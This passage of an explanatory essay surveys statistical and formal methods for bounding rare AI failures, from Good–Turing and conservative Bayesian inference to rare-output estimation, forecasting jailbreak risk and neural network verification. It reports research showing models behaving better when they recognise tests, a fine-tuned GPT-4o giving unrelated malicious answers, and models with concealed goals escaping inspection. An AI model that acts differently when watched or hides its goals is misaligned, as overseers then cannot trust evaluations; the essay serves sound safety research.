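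Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suppressed internal activity linked to this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 10,000 of a million clean tests give any information about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from three in a million to three in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that is up to 300,000 failures instead of 3,000. Nobody knows what percentage of tests today's models recognise, so nobody can make this correction for them.

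### Cases of a kind nobody has seen

A developer can at least estimate how much of real use lies outside the cases collected so far. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases seen so far

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 real requests and sorts them into kinds, and 120 of the kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next request is of a kind not in the collection is about 120 ÷ 10,000, or 1.2%. At a million requests a day, about 12,000 requests a day would be of kinds not in the collection.

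This works because the next request to arrive is like one removed at random from the collection, in that each is a random request compared with a large collection. The removed request's kind will be missing from the remaining 9,999 only if it was the sole example, as 120 of the 10,000 requests are. The chance that the next request is of a new kind is therefore almost the same, about 120 in 10,000.

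The estimate is most useful when a developer builds tests from past cases. If the developer writes 100 variations on each of the 10,000 requests, they will have a million tests, but about 1.2% of real use will be unlike any of them. The 3 ÷ n rule gives no upper limit on the failure rate in that 1.2%.

However, the estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the requests. With very broad kinds, such as "coding" and "medicine", hardly any will appear only once and the estimate will be close to zero. If every difference in wording counts as a new kind, it will be close to 100%. The developer needs to know which differences affect the model's behavior, and that takes some understanding of how the model works. The developer also can't tell from the estimate whether the new kinds are dangerous.

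### Starting from confidence in the design

Aircraft fly safely without 115,000 years of testing because their manufacturers and regulators also examine how they work. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation regulators ask for evidence that the developers of software and other complex designs followed high-quality practices. They do not ask for statistical proof that these designs meet the billion-hour target. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical testing.

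Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that there is no scientific basis for saying that a particular set of precautions keeps software's failure rate below a particular number. They think evidence of good practice can instead support the claim that the software probably contains no dangerous faults. Software doesn't wear out, so if it has no such faults, it will never cause a dangerous failure, however long people use it under the same conditions.

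Suppose engineers have examined a simple control program and are justifiably 95% confident that it has no faults. If it does have faults, it fails with some unknown probability q on each use. If the program passes n tests, how likely is it to pass the next 10n?

If the program is faulty, its chance of passing the n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Call this x. Its chance of passing all 11n is then x¹¹. A fault-free program passes everything, so by Bayes' theorem

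chance that the next 10n are clean = (0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05x)

The engineers do not know x, so they look for the value between 0 and 1 that gives the worst answer. The answer is 1 if x is 0, because any faulty program would already have failed, and also if x is 1, because the faults never cause a failure. The minimum is about 0.964, at x ≈ 0.784. A program with this value of x fails about once in every 4n uses, so it has a 78% chance of passing the n tests but only a 9% chance of getting through the next 10n uses.

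This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst case always puts the whole 5% on a single failure rate. Spreading it over several rates would give a more favorable result, so the engineers don't need to guess how the 5% is distributed.

The uniform prior gives a much lower prediction for the same tests. Putting m = 10n into the earlier formula gives (n + 1) ÷ (11n + 1), or about 0.09. Most of the difference comes from the starting assumption that the program had at least a 95% chance of never failing. The tests raised the guaranteed chance of no failure in the next 10n uses only to 96%. Testing adds more when the engineers are less sure at the start or predict less far ahead. The table gives the worst-case results for several starting points.

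| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Chance that the next n uses are clean | Chance that the next 10n uses are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Uniform prior, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Looking for the worst case keeps engineers from becoming overconfident by using a uniform prior. If they know nothing about how often a faulty program fails, they might treat all failure rates as equally likely for a faulty program. This seems cautious because it implies that a faulty program fails half the time on average. But a program that bad would almost certainly fail within a few tests, so a few clean tests would practically prove that there are no faults. With 50% initial confidence that the program has no faults and 1,000 clean tests, this prior gives a 99.9% chance that the next 10,000 uses are clean,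 while the worst case is 60%.

The worst-case result holds only for the prediction it was calculated for. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that different predictions have different worst-case priors, so predicting the next 20n uses means redoing the minimisation. A 95% chance of having no faults also leaves open what to do about the other 5%. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software that has a 90% chance of being free of catastrophic faults but might fail on 1% of flights if it is faulty. Most people would find that unacceptable and would want evidence that even a faulty version would rarely fail.

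A single failure would invalidate the calculation, since it would prove that the program is not fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers normally withdraw a product that has failed and look for the fault. That is reasonable when the first failure is minor and points to something worse, but it doesn't help if the first failure is the catastrophe.

### Building confidence through early use

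Even if strong prior confidence in the design reduces the testing needed by a factor of ten, confidence in a billion hours of safe flight would still require 100 million hours of testing. But the manufacturer does not need confidence in all billion hours on the first day. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a new aircraft type might fly only about 100,000 hours in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing would then be enough to support that. If the first year passes without a failure, those 100,000 hours help to justify more flying in the second year, and so on, in a process known as bootstrapping.

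How quickly a fleet can grow in this way depends on the engineers' initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues assume that the engineers are 92% sure the design has no faults and want a 95% chance of no accidents. After driving some distance without an accident, the fleet can then drive about five times as far again. A fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can run for another ten. If the factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time, so reaching six times the original distance takes only √6, or about 2.45, times as long. After one safe year, the growing fleet could therefore run for less than a year and a half more.

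A sudden expansion uses up this allowance faster. In one example, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted place, such as a mine, for two years and then adds ten a month, and the period it can be confident about drops to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the period never drops below about 15 months.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, thinks that bootstrapping puts the public at undue risk. In a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman rejected arguments based on accumulated test driving, and the outline, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), describes "safety testing" without a human driver as itself unsafe. During the early stages, people on the road are exposed to a system the company has not yet shown to be safe. Koopman would build up the safety case in stages instead of relying on the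 test driving.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. They reply that the risk is tolerable at every stage, because the company expands only as far as its evidence allows, and that the risk falls as experience accumulates. They also write that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence. This may overstate the agreement, since in the talk Koopman also criticised arguments that a vehicle is "probably perfect", which is close to what a 95% chance of having no faults means. Their reply depends on the prior confidence being justified. If the true figure is 50% rather than 95%, the public faces a 40% worst-case chance of an accident during the next 10n uses, instead of 4%.

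Changes to the system make bootstrapping harder to apply. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that carries confidence over from one version of a vehicle's software to the next by assuming that the change is an improvement. Engineers may be able to show that a small repair to an ordinary program is an improvement. Assuming the same about a change to a neural network is bold, because fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also changed how it answered questions unrelated to code.

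### Why nobody can justify the 95% for AI

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to justify confidence that software has no faults. An organisation might have used the same process to make a series of similar products that all turned out well, or it might use checks, such as mathematical proof, that are known from experience to catch nearly all faults. Neither gives certainty, because a product that has never failed may still contain a fault. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) therefore proposed experiments to test whether predictions based on such confidence come true. Even for conventional software, a claim of 95% confidence that there are no faults rests partly on expert judgement.

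AI developers have much less evidence to rely on. Their earlier models are known to have failed, so they can't point to a good record with similar products. They also lack a check that catches nearly all the faults in a network. Bloomfield and Rushby write that checking an implementation in conventional engineering largely depends on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours".

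Developers could instead make the weaker claim that the failure rate is probably below some very small number. Bishop and colleagues show how to adapt the calculation, but the number has to be small enough that failures at that rate would hardly matter over the period in question. If people use a model a billion times a day, one failure per billion uses means about one failure a day. The developer would have to justify a much lower rate before testing, and testing could not show a rate that low.

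Bishop and colleagues think some simple safety monitors might deserve high confidence, such as one that brakes an automated mine truck when a laser sensor detects an obstacle. They do not think this would work for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations are too varied for a simple rule. It is even harder to imagine a simple monitor that could recognise every dangerous answer from a general-purpose language model.

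If the developer has no justified confidence that the model is free of faults, the 0.95 in the formula becomes 0, and the worst-case chance that the next 10n uses are clean becomes x¹⁰, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The developer can then use only the 3 ÷ n rule, which is no more reliable than the sample of tests, the judge and the assumption that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

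## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

From clean tests alone, a developer can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about three divided by the number of tests. Measuring the rate takes even more runs, because the developer needs some failures to count. If a failure has probability p, then n random runs contain about np failures, and

relative error of the estimate ≈ 1 ÷ √(np)

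To estimate a failure probability p to within about 10%, the developer needs to see around 100 failures, which takes about 100 ÷ p runs. For a one-in-a-billion failure, that means 100 billion runs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate tiny probabilities from far fewer runs. These methods mostly use information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out, such as the model's internal activity.

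### One token and a known distribution of inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, pose a very simple form of the problem. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Here, the model always outputs the token with the highest score. The task is to estimate the probability that a given model outputs a particular target token when its input is drawn at random from a given distribution.

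The researchers used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of inputs, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They drew each token independently, so most inputs were gibberish. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536. With so few runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is one in 10 billion or one in a billion billion.

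### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, researchers draw inputs from a new distribution that makes the failure much more common, and then correct for the change. Each failure counts as

original probability of the input ÷ new probability of the input

and the estimate is the total divided by the number of samples.

Suppose a word occurs in one prompt in 100,000, and the model fails on a fifth of the prompts that contain it. The failure rate is two in a million, so 1,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly produce no failures. A researcher who suspects the word can put it in half of the 1,000 prompts, and about 100 of them will cause a failure. Prompts with the word are now 50,000 times as common as before, so each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. The estimated rate is 100 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 1,000, which is the correct two in a million.

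Suppose another word is equally rare and harmful, but the researcher doesn't know about it. The true rate is then four in a million, but the estimate will nearly always stay at two in a million. About once in 1,000 attempts, the unknown word will turn up and cause a failure, and the estimate will jump to about one in 500. The estimates therefore average out to the true rate, even though nearly all of them are too low.

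Wu and Hilton automated the search for triggering inputs in two ways. The first method calculates how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's score, and makes the helpful tokens more common. The second is a random walk that changes one token at a time and favours inputs with a higher target score, which can find tokens that work only in combination. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

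Either way, somebody has to find inputs that trigger the failure, which can be infeasible even when the failure's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but we can estimate that string's probability by treating the output as random.

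### Recombining internal activity

Wu and Hilton use quadratic logit decomposition to try to estimate how likely a failure is without needing inputs that trigger it. (A logit is a token's score.) Just before their models score the tokens, the internal activity consists of 512 numbers, which the researchers record for many ordinary inputs. They find the direction in which the activity would most plausibly have to move for the target token to score highest, and split each record into the part along that direction and the remainder. Then they pair the first part of each record with the remainder of each of the others and count the pairs in which the target would score highest.

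Pairing the first part of each run with the second part of every run turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion pairs. Suppose the target output appears only when both parts are unusual enough, and each part is that unusual once in 10,000 runs. If the parts are independent, both will be that unusual once in 100 million runs, so the researchers would be very unlikely to see this in 65,536 runs. But they would see each part separately six or seven times, which gives about 43 pairs that produce the target, or one in 100 million.

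The method assumes independence, as the reactor's fault tree did. Wu and Hilton choose the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be linked at their extremes. The estimate is too low if the parts tend to be extreme together, and too high if they rarely are. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

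### Multilevel splitting

Engineers have long used multilevel splitting to estimate how often structures fail. They divide the path to a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely:

chance of failure = chance of reaching level 1 × chance of reaching level 2 from level 1 × … × chance of failure from the last level

For a language model, the levels can be gaps between the target's score and the winning score. Suppose researchers run 1,000 inputs and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps, all of them below 12 points. They copy these 100 cases and vary the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes the gap back above 12, until they have 1,000 new cases. The best 100 of these might have gaps below 9 points, and the researchers repeat the process from there. If they do this five times, and the target wins in 300 of the final 1,000 cases, the estimate is

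0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.000003

or three in a million, although no set contained more than 1,000 cases. For a probability of one in 100,000, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, put the cost at about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling.

The method needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. If a model misbehaves only on seeing an exact password, there may be no intermediate scores. *SCARCE* describes how to learn a score from labelled examples of failures. The researchers applied it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, using the internal activity of a model that judges whether text is safe. Their estimates differed from directly sampled rates by 2.6% on average, though the sampled rates were uncertain by about 28%. They also had to assume what fraction of users are attackers, which a developer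 would have to guess before release.

### Which errors matter more

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared these approaches on Wu and Hilton's one-, two- and four-layer models. Text is hard to vary in small steps, so for multilevel splitting they varied the models' internal activity instead. A drawback is that some of the resulting patterns may not correspond to any possible text.

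Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates were closest to the true values overall but more scattered, and a few were far too low.

The choice between these methods depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with

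penalty = r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability ÷ estimate

The penalty is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, about 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu instead designed a penalty that stays finite at zero and can be set to penalize underestimates more or less heavily. When it penalized errors in both directions about equally, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting because it usually overestimated.

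A developer worried about a catastrophe would therefore have some reason to prefer the less accurate method, because a false alarm might delay a release while a missed danger might kill people. But the developer would need to know that the method also overestimates for their own model, and Parulekar and Liu tested only models with four layers or fewer. They describe the splitting estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Even the "true" values are imprecise for the rarest outputs. A one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability has a typical error of about 48%.

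### Whole answers from larger models

Deployed models usually choose each token partly at random, so one prompt can produce a million safe answers and then a dangerous one. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model gives a specified output to a fixed prompt. They copy the model and adjust the copy's parameters until it produces that output often, penalizing it for drifting too far from the original. They sample answers from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy.

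Most of the test events were very simple, such as a given token appearing somewhere in 50 tokens of text from GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million weights. For ten events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 answers from the copy to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including the computation used to train the copy, the method still took roughly 950 times less computation than plain sampling. The saving was much smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, the method took at best about 11 times less computation overall.

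*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar method for harmful answers, in which researchers push the model's internal activity in a harmful direction instead of retraining it. According to Yang and colleagues, this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling at probabilities around one in 10,000. So far, researchers have reduced the number of samples most for events that don't matter in themselves.

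One reason is that they can check the estimated probability of a single token by calculating it another way. Yang and colleagues say that realistic failures lack such verifiable reference values. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the copy has learned only some of the ways to produce the output, like the researcher who knew about only one of the two harmful words. The copy's samples can look consistent even when they leave out the other ways.

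### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A developer who has tried only 1,000 queries may also want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a query that gets a safe answer once may still get a dangerous one on another attempt. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. A developer can use it to rank queries by risk even if none has yet produced a dangerous answer.

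They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If the probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

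| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a bad answer from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest test queries. The result follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

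The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude models and requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the sampled queries instead of the riskiest few.

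Many small risks can also add up, even if no single query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

These are good results for a method that requires so little testing, but the forecast extends an observed pattern beyond the measured range, as a trend line from T2's ordinary batches does. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to 500,000 queries, while popular models receive billions a day. They also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their prompts after seeing what works would break that assumption.

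### Calculating the answer from the weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that for one kind of neural network, a calculation can replace sampling, much as the wall-stress formula does for a pressure vessel. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of layers in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. "Wide" means each layer has many units, and "random" means the weights are random numbers, as they are before training.

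If a single unit receives a random number from the standard bell curve and outputs that number when it is positive and zero otherwise, its average output is exactly 1 ÷ √(2π), or about 0.399. Calculus gives this answer without any samples, whereas an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

The researchers extend this kind of calculation to the whole network. They start with the distribution of inputs and work out approximately how each layer changes it, tracking the average of each unit and how the units vary together. More detailed versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The researchers proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, the error of the approximation shrinks as the layers get wider. They also proved that, for small enough errors, their best version needs less computing time than sampling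 by a factor proportional to the width.

In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had an average squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. For events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, their typical error was under 30%. Plain sampling would need more than six million runs to match that accuracy.

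These guarantees apply only to untrained networks. Training adjusts the weights together, which creates patterns that the calculation does not account for. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with the usual method, perhaps because its weights were no longer random. They suggest separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this for future work. They would probably also need a record of how training produced the structure. The inputs were also random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable formula for the prompts people type. For trained models, calculation from the weights is still a research programme, as are most proofs about how large networks behave.

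### The failure has to be named first

The procedure in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) begins by defining the rare event. The main example is how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability formula. Every method here needs such a definition, because a computer has to check in each case whether the event has happened.

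The definition of failure can be fairly loose. Wu and Hilton suggest that "buggy code" could mean code in which GPT-4 finds a bug. But when failures are very rare, even an excellent judge makes too many mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one good answer in a million, and the true failure rate is one in a billion, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

Researchers also have to specify the inputs, which is particularly difficult if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Wu and Hilton propose using a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in real use, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output. Researchers would still have to define catastrophe, and Wu and Hilton add that the definition would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

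None of these methods can measure a failure that nobody has thought to define. The version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes gave malicious answers to other questions too, and even a perfect estimate of how often it wrote security flaws would not have included those answers.

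## Excluding failures by examining how the system works inside

For a neural network, the equivalent of the engineer's pressure-vessel calculation would be an explanation of the weights that lets someone prove how the network behaves on every input of a given kind. Researchers have managed this for very small networks and measured how an incomplete explanation affects the proof.

### Proofs built on an explanation

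*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running a copy on every one proves its exact accuracy. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to the input would multiply that by about 80.

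To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the network does its task. It has a single layer of attention, which gives each number in the list a share of a fixed total. Raising a number by one multiplies its share by about 3.4 relative to the others, and the network outputs the number with the largest share. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Given 5, 10, 12 and 9, the network puts about 90% of its attention on the 12 and 8% on the 10.

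Part of this explanation allows one check to cover many lists. The researchers proved that a network of this design must get a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. Each simpler list keeps the original's largest and last numbers and contains at most one other value. For 5, 10, 12, 9, the simpler lists use only 12, 9 and 5, or only 12, 9 and 10. There are at most 64³ (about 260,000) such combinations, however long the original list is.

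The shortest proofs use the whole explanation and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation, with careful approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, with a cruder approximation of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

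The component in the last row has almost no effect on the network's answers. The guarantee collapses because the approximation gives little information about the component, so the proof has to cover the worst behavior that the approximation doesn't rule out.

Even the 95.3% guarantee is weak by the standards of safety engineering. The networks fail on about 0.08% of lists, but the proof excludes only failure rates above 4.7%, nearly 60 times higher. A proof of this kind could rule out a catastrophic failure only if the failure rate it allowed were close to zero.

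Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally needed more understanding, which they measured by how few quantities an explanation left unexplained. More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others. Where it was closer, a proof of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy. The relationship was moderate, explaining 41% of the variation for the strategy where it was clearest.

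Researchers can grade an explanation by how tight a guarantee it leads to, because an explanation that leads to a tight guarantee must have captured something real about the weights. They need a way to grade explanations because two can seem valid and still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups explained the same model in ways that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that later work on networks that had learned a more abstract kind of arithmetic also found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

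### Small errors that compound

Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that any explanation leaves out small details that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. They simplified three of the network's tables of weights separately, and each simplification was nearly right. But they could not explain how the leftover errors combined, so their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

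The problem gets worse with depth. In a network with many layers, a simple version of the calculation is

error limit after a layer = K × error limit before it + new error in this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about 1,000 times the error from a single layer. In the real network the errors might mostly cancel out, but a proof can use that only if somebody can show why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, as researchers do when they estimate a network's output from its weights.

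The other obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into candidate features across many layers at once. Much of the error in the resulting proof comes from features that act on the same unit together. In a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of what a unit received from all features. Training the crosscoder to keep features apart raised this to 80% but made its description of the model's activity about 20% less accurate. The method gives a meaningful guarantee for some individual layers, but not yet for the whole model.

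### Formal verification

Researchers in formal verification mostly do without an explanation. They ask a narrower question about a network and let a program search for a proof. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the task as deciding whether an output property holds for every input in a given set. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. For a picture x₀ that the network labels correctly, it says

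label(x) = label(x₀) for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in any pixel

The program calculates the range of values that each unit can take, layer by layer. A simple method quickly overestimates these ranges. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, so that their sum and their difference each lie between −2 and 2. If the next unit adds the sum to the difference, the result is twice the first input, so it also lies between −2 and 2. But a program that has kept only the two ranges will calculate −4 to 4. These overestimates compound from layer to layer, and the same compounding spoils the compact proofs.

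Better programs keep track of how each unit depends on the original inputs. If the ranges are still too wide to rule out a failure, the programs split the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and examine each separately. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. The programs can usually dismiss huge numbers of these together, but the problem is NP-complete for the most common type of network, which means that no known method is always fast. Computer memory is often the practical limit.

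An annual competition gives a good picture of what is possible. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that 13 programs tried to solve in 2026. Three of them show how the scope of the property tends to shrink as networks grow:

| What the network does | Number of weights | Inputs that the property covers |
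|---|---|---|
| Judges whether a controlled machine is in a safe state | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits, described by two to six measurements |
| Advises aircraft on how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Recognises photographs | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to some or all of its pixels |

The organisers set these problems, and the programs did not solve all of them. The changes to the input can also be tiny. In a test for indoor robots, the property covers camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

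Networks are easier to verify if their developers train them for it, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained in this way to classify small photographs. One network, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 of the brightness scale, labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly. The winning program could prove that the label was both correct and robust for 66.0%. For a network trained to tolerate changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

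Some programs can now handle networks with 100 million weights on well-chosen problems. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a network of this size that plans the loading of Airbus transport aircraft. The researchers let the inputs to ten planning problems vary by 5% and proved the network robust on four of them.

Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, so a proof can't check them one at a time and has to use some structure in the inputs or the model. The competition included two image networks built on the same design as language models, but the contributors had cut them down to two and three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks labelled only about 60% of pictures correctly.

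The programs can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. The winner solved 3,164 problems and had only one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### A proof covers only what somebody wrote down

A correct proof of local robustness completely rules out one failure, but only for one picture and for changes within a set limit. If the picture shows a road sign, the proof doesn't cover the same sign in fog or with a sticker on it. Someone would have to describe fog mathematically before a program could prove anything about it. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that formal methods require a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that if we had one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore."

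Even a proof intended for safety can leave out much of a system, as one of the competition's problems shows. In it, small networks sort sentences, for example to recognise medical questions that a chatbot should treat with care. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The task is to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every list inside certain boxes, which researchers drew around the paraphrases of known sentences. Nobody has verified the language model. If it places an unusual wording of a dangerous question outside every box, the proof does not cover that question.

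*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove things about the consequences of an AI system's actions as well as its outputs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a chemical reactor, the world model might contain the equations for heat and pressure, and the specification might be that the pressure never exceeds 75 psi.

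One advantage of this proposal is that it may not require anyone to understand the network. The verifier could check each plan the network produces and reject any it cannot prove safe. Checking a plan against a few equations could be manageable even though finding one may be difficult.

The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. At the Louisville plant, a proof based on the staff's beliefs about the chemistry would have succeeded, because those beliefs left out the decomposition of the sugar. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that researchers are nowhere near having accurate enough models of things like the human body, or complete enough measurements of their starting state. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that early uses can be narrow. That makes the proposal plausible for a reactor or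 a power grid, but it is much less clear what the world model would be for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Since nobody can prove much about large models, researchers also look inside them for signs of particular problems, such as a goal that the model conceals. If they find one, they have learned something important. If they find nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely they were to find a hidden goal that was there. Call this probability d, and let h be the probability of a hidden goal before the inspection. Assuming that harmless models always pass,

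chance of a hidden goal after a clean inspection = h(1 − d) ÷ (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

If the chance of a hidden goal before inspection (h) is 10%, and the chance that an inspection would detect such a goal (d) is 50%, a clean inspection lowers the chance of a hidden goal only to 5.3%. With d at 90% it falls to 1.1%, and with d at 99% to 0.1%. An inspector who doesn't know d therefore can't tell how much a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal.

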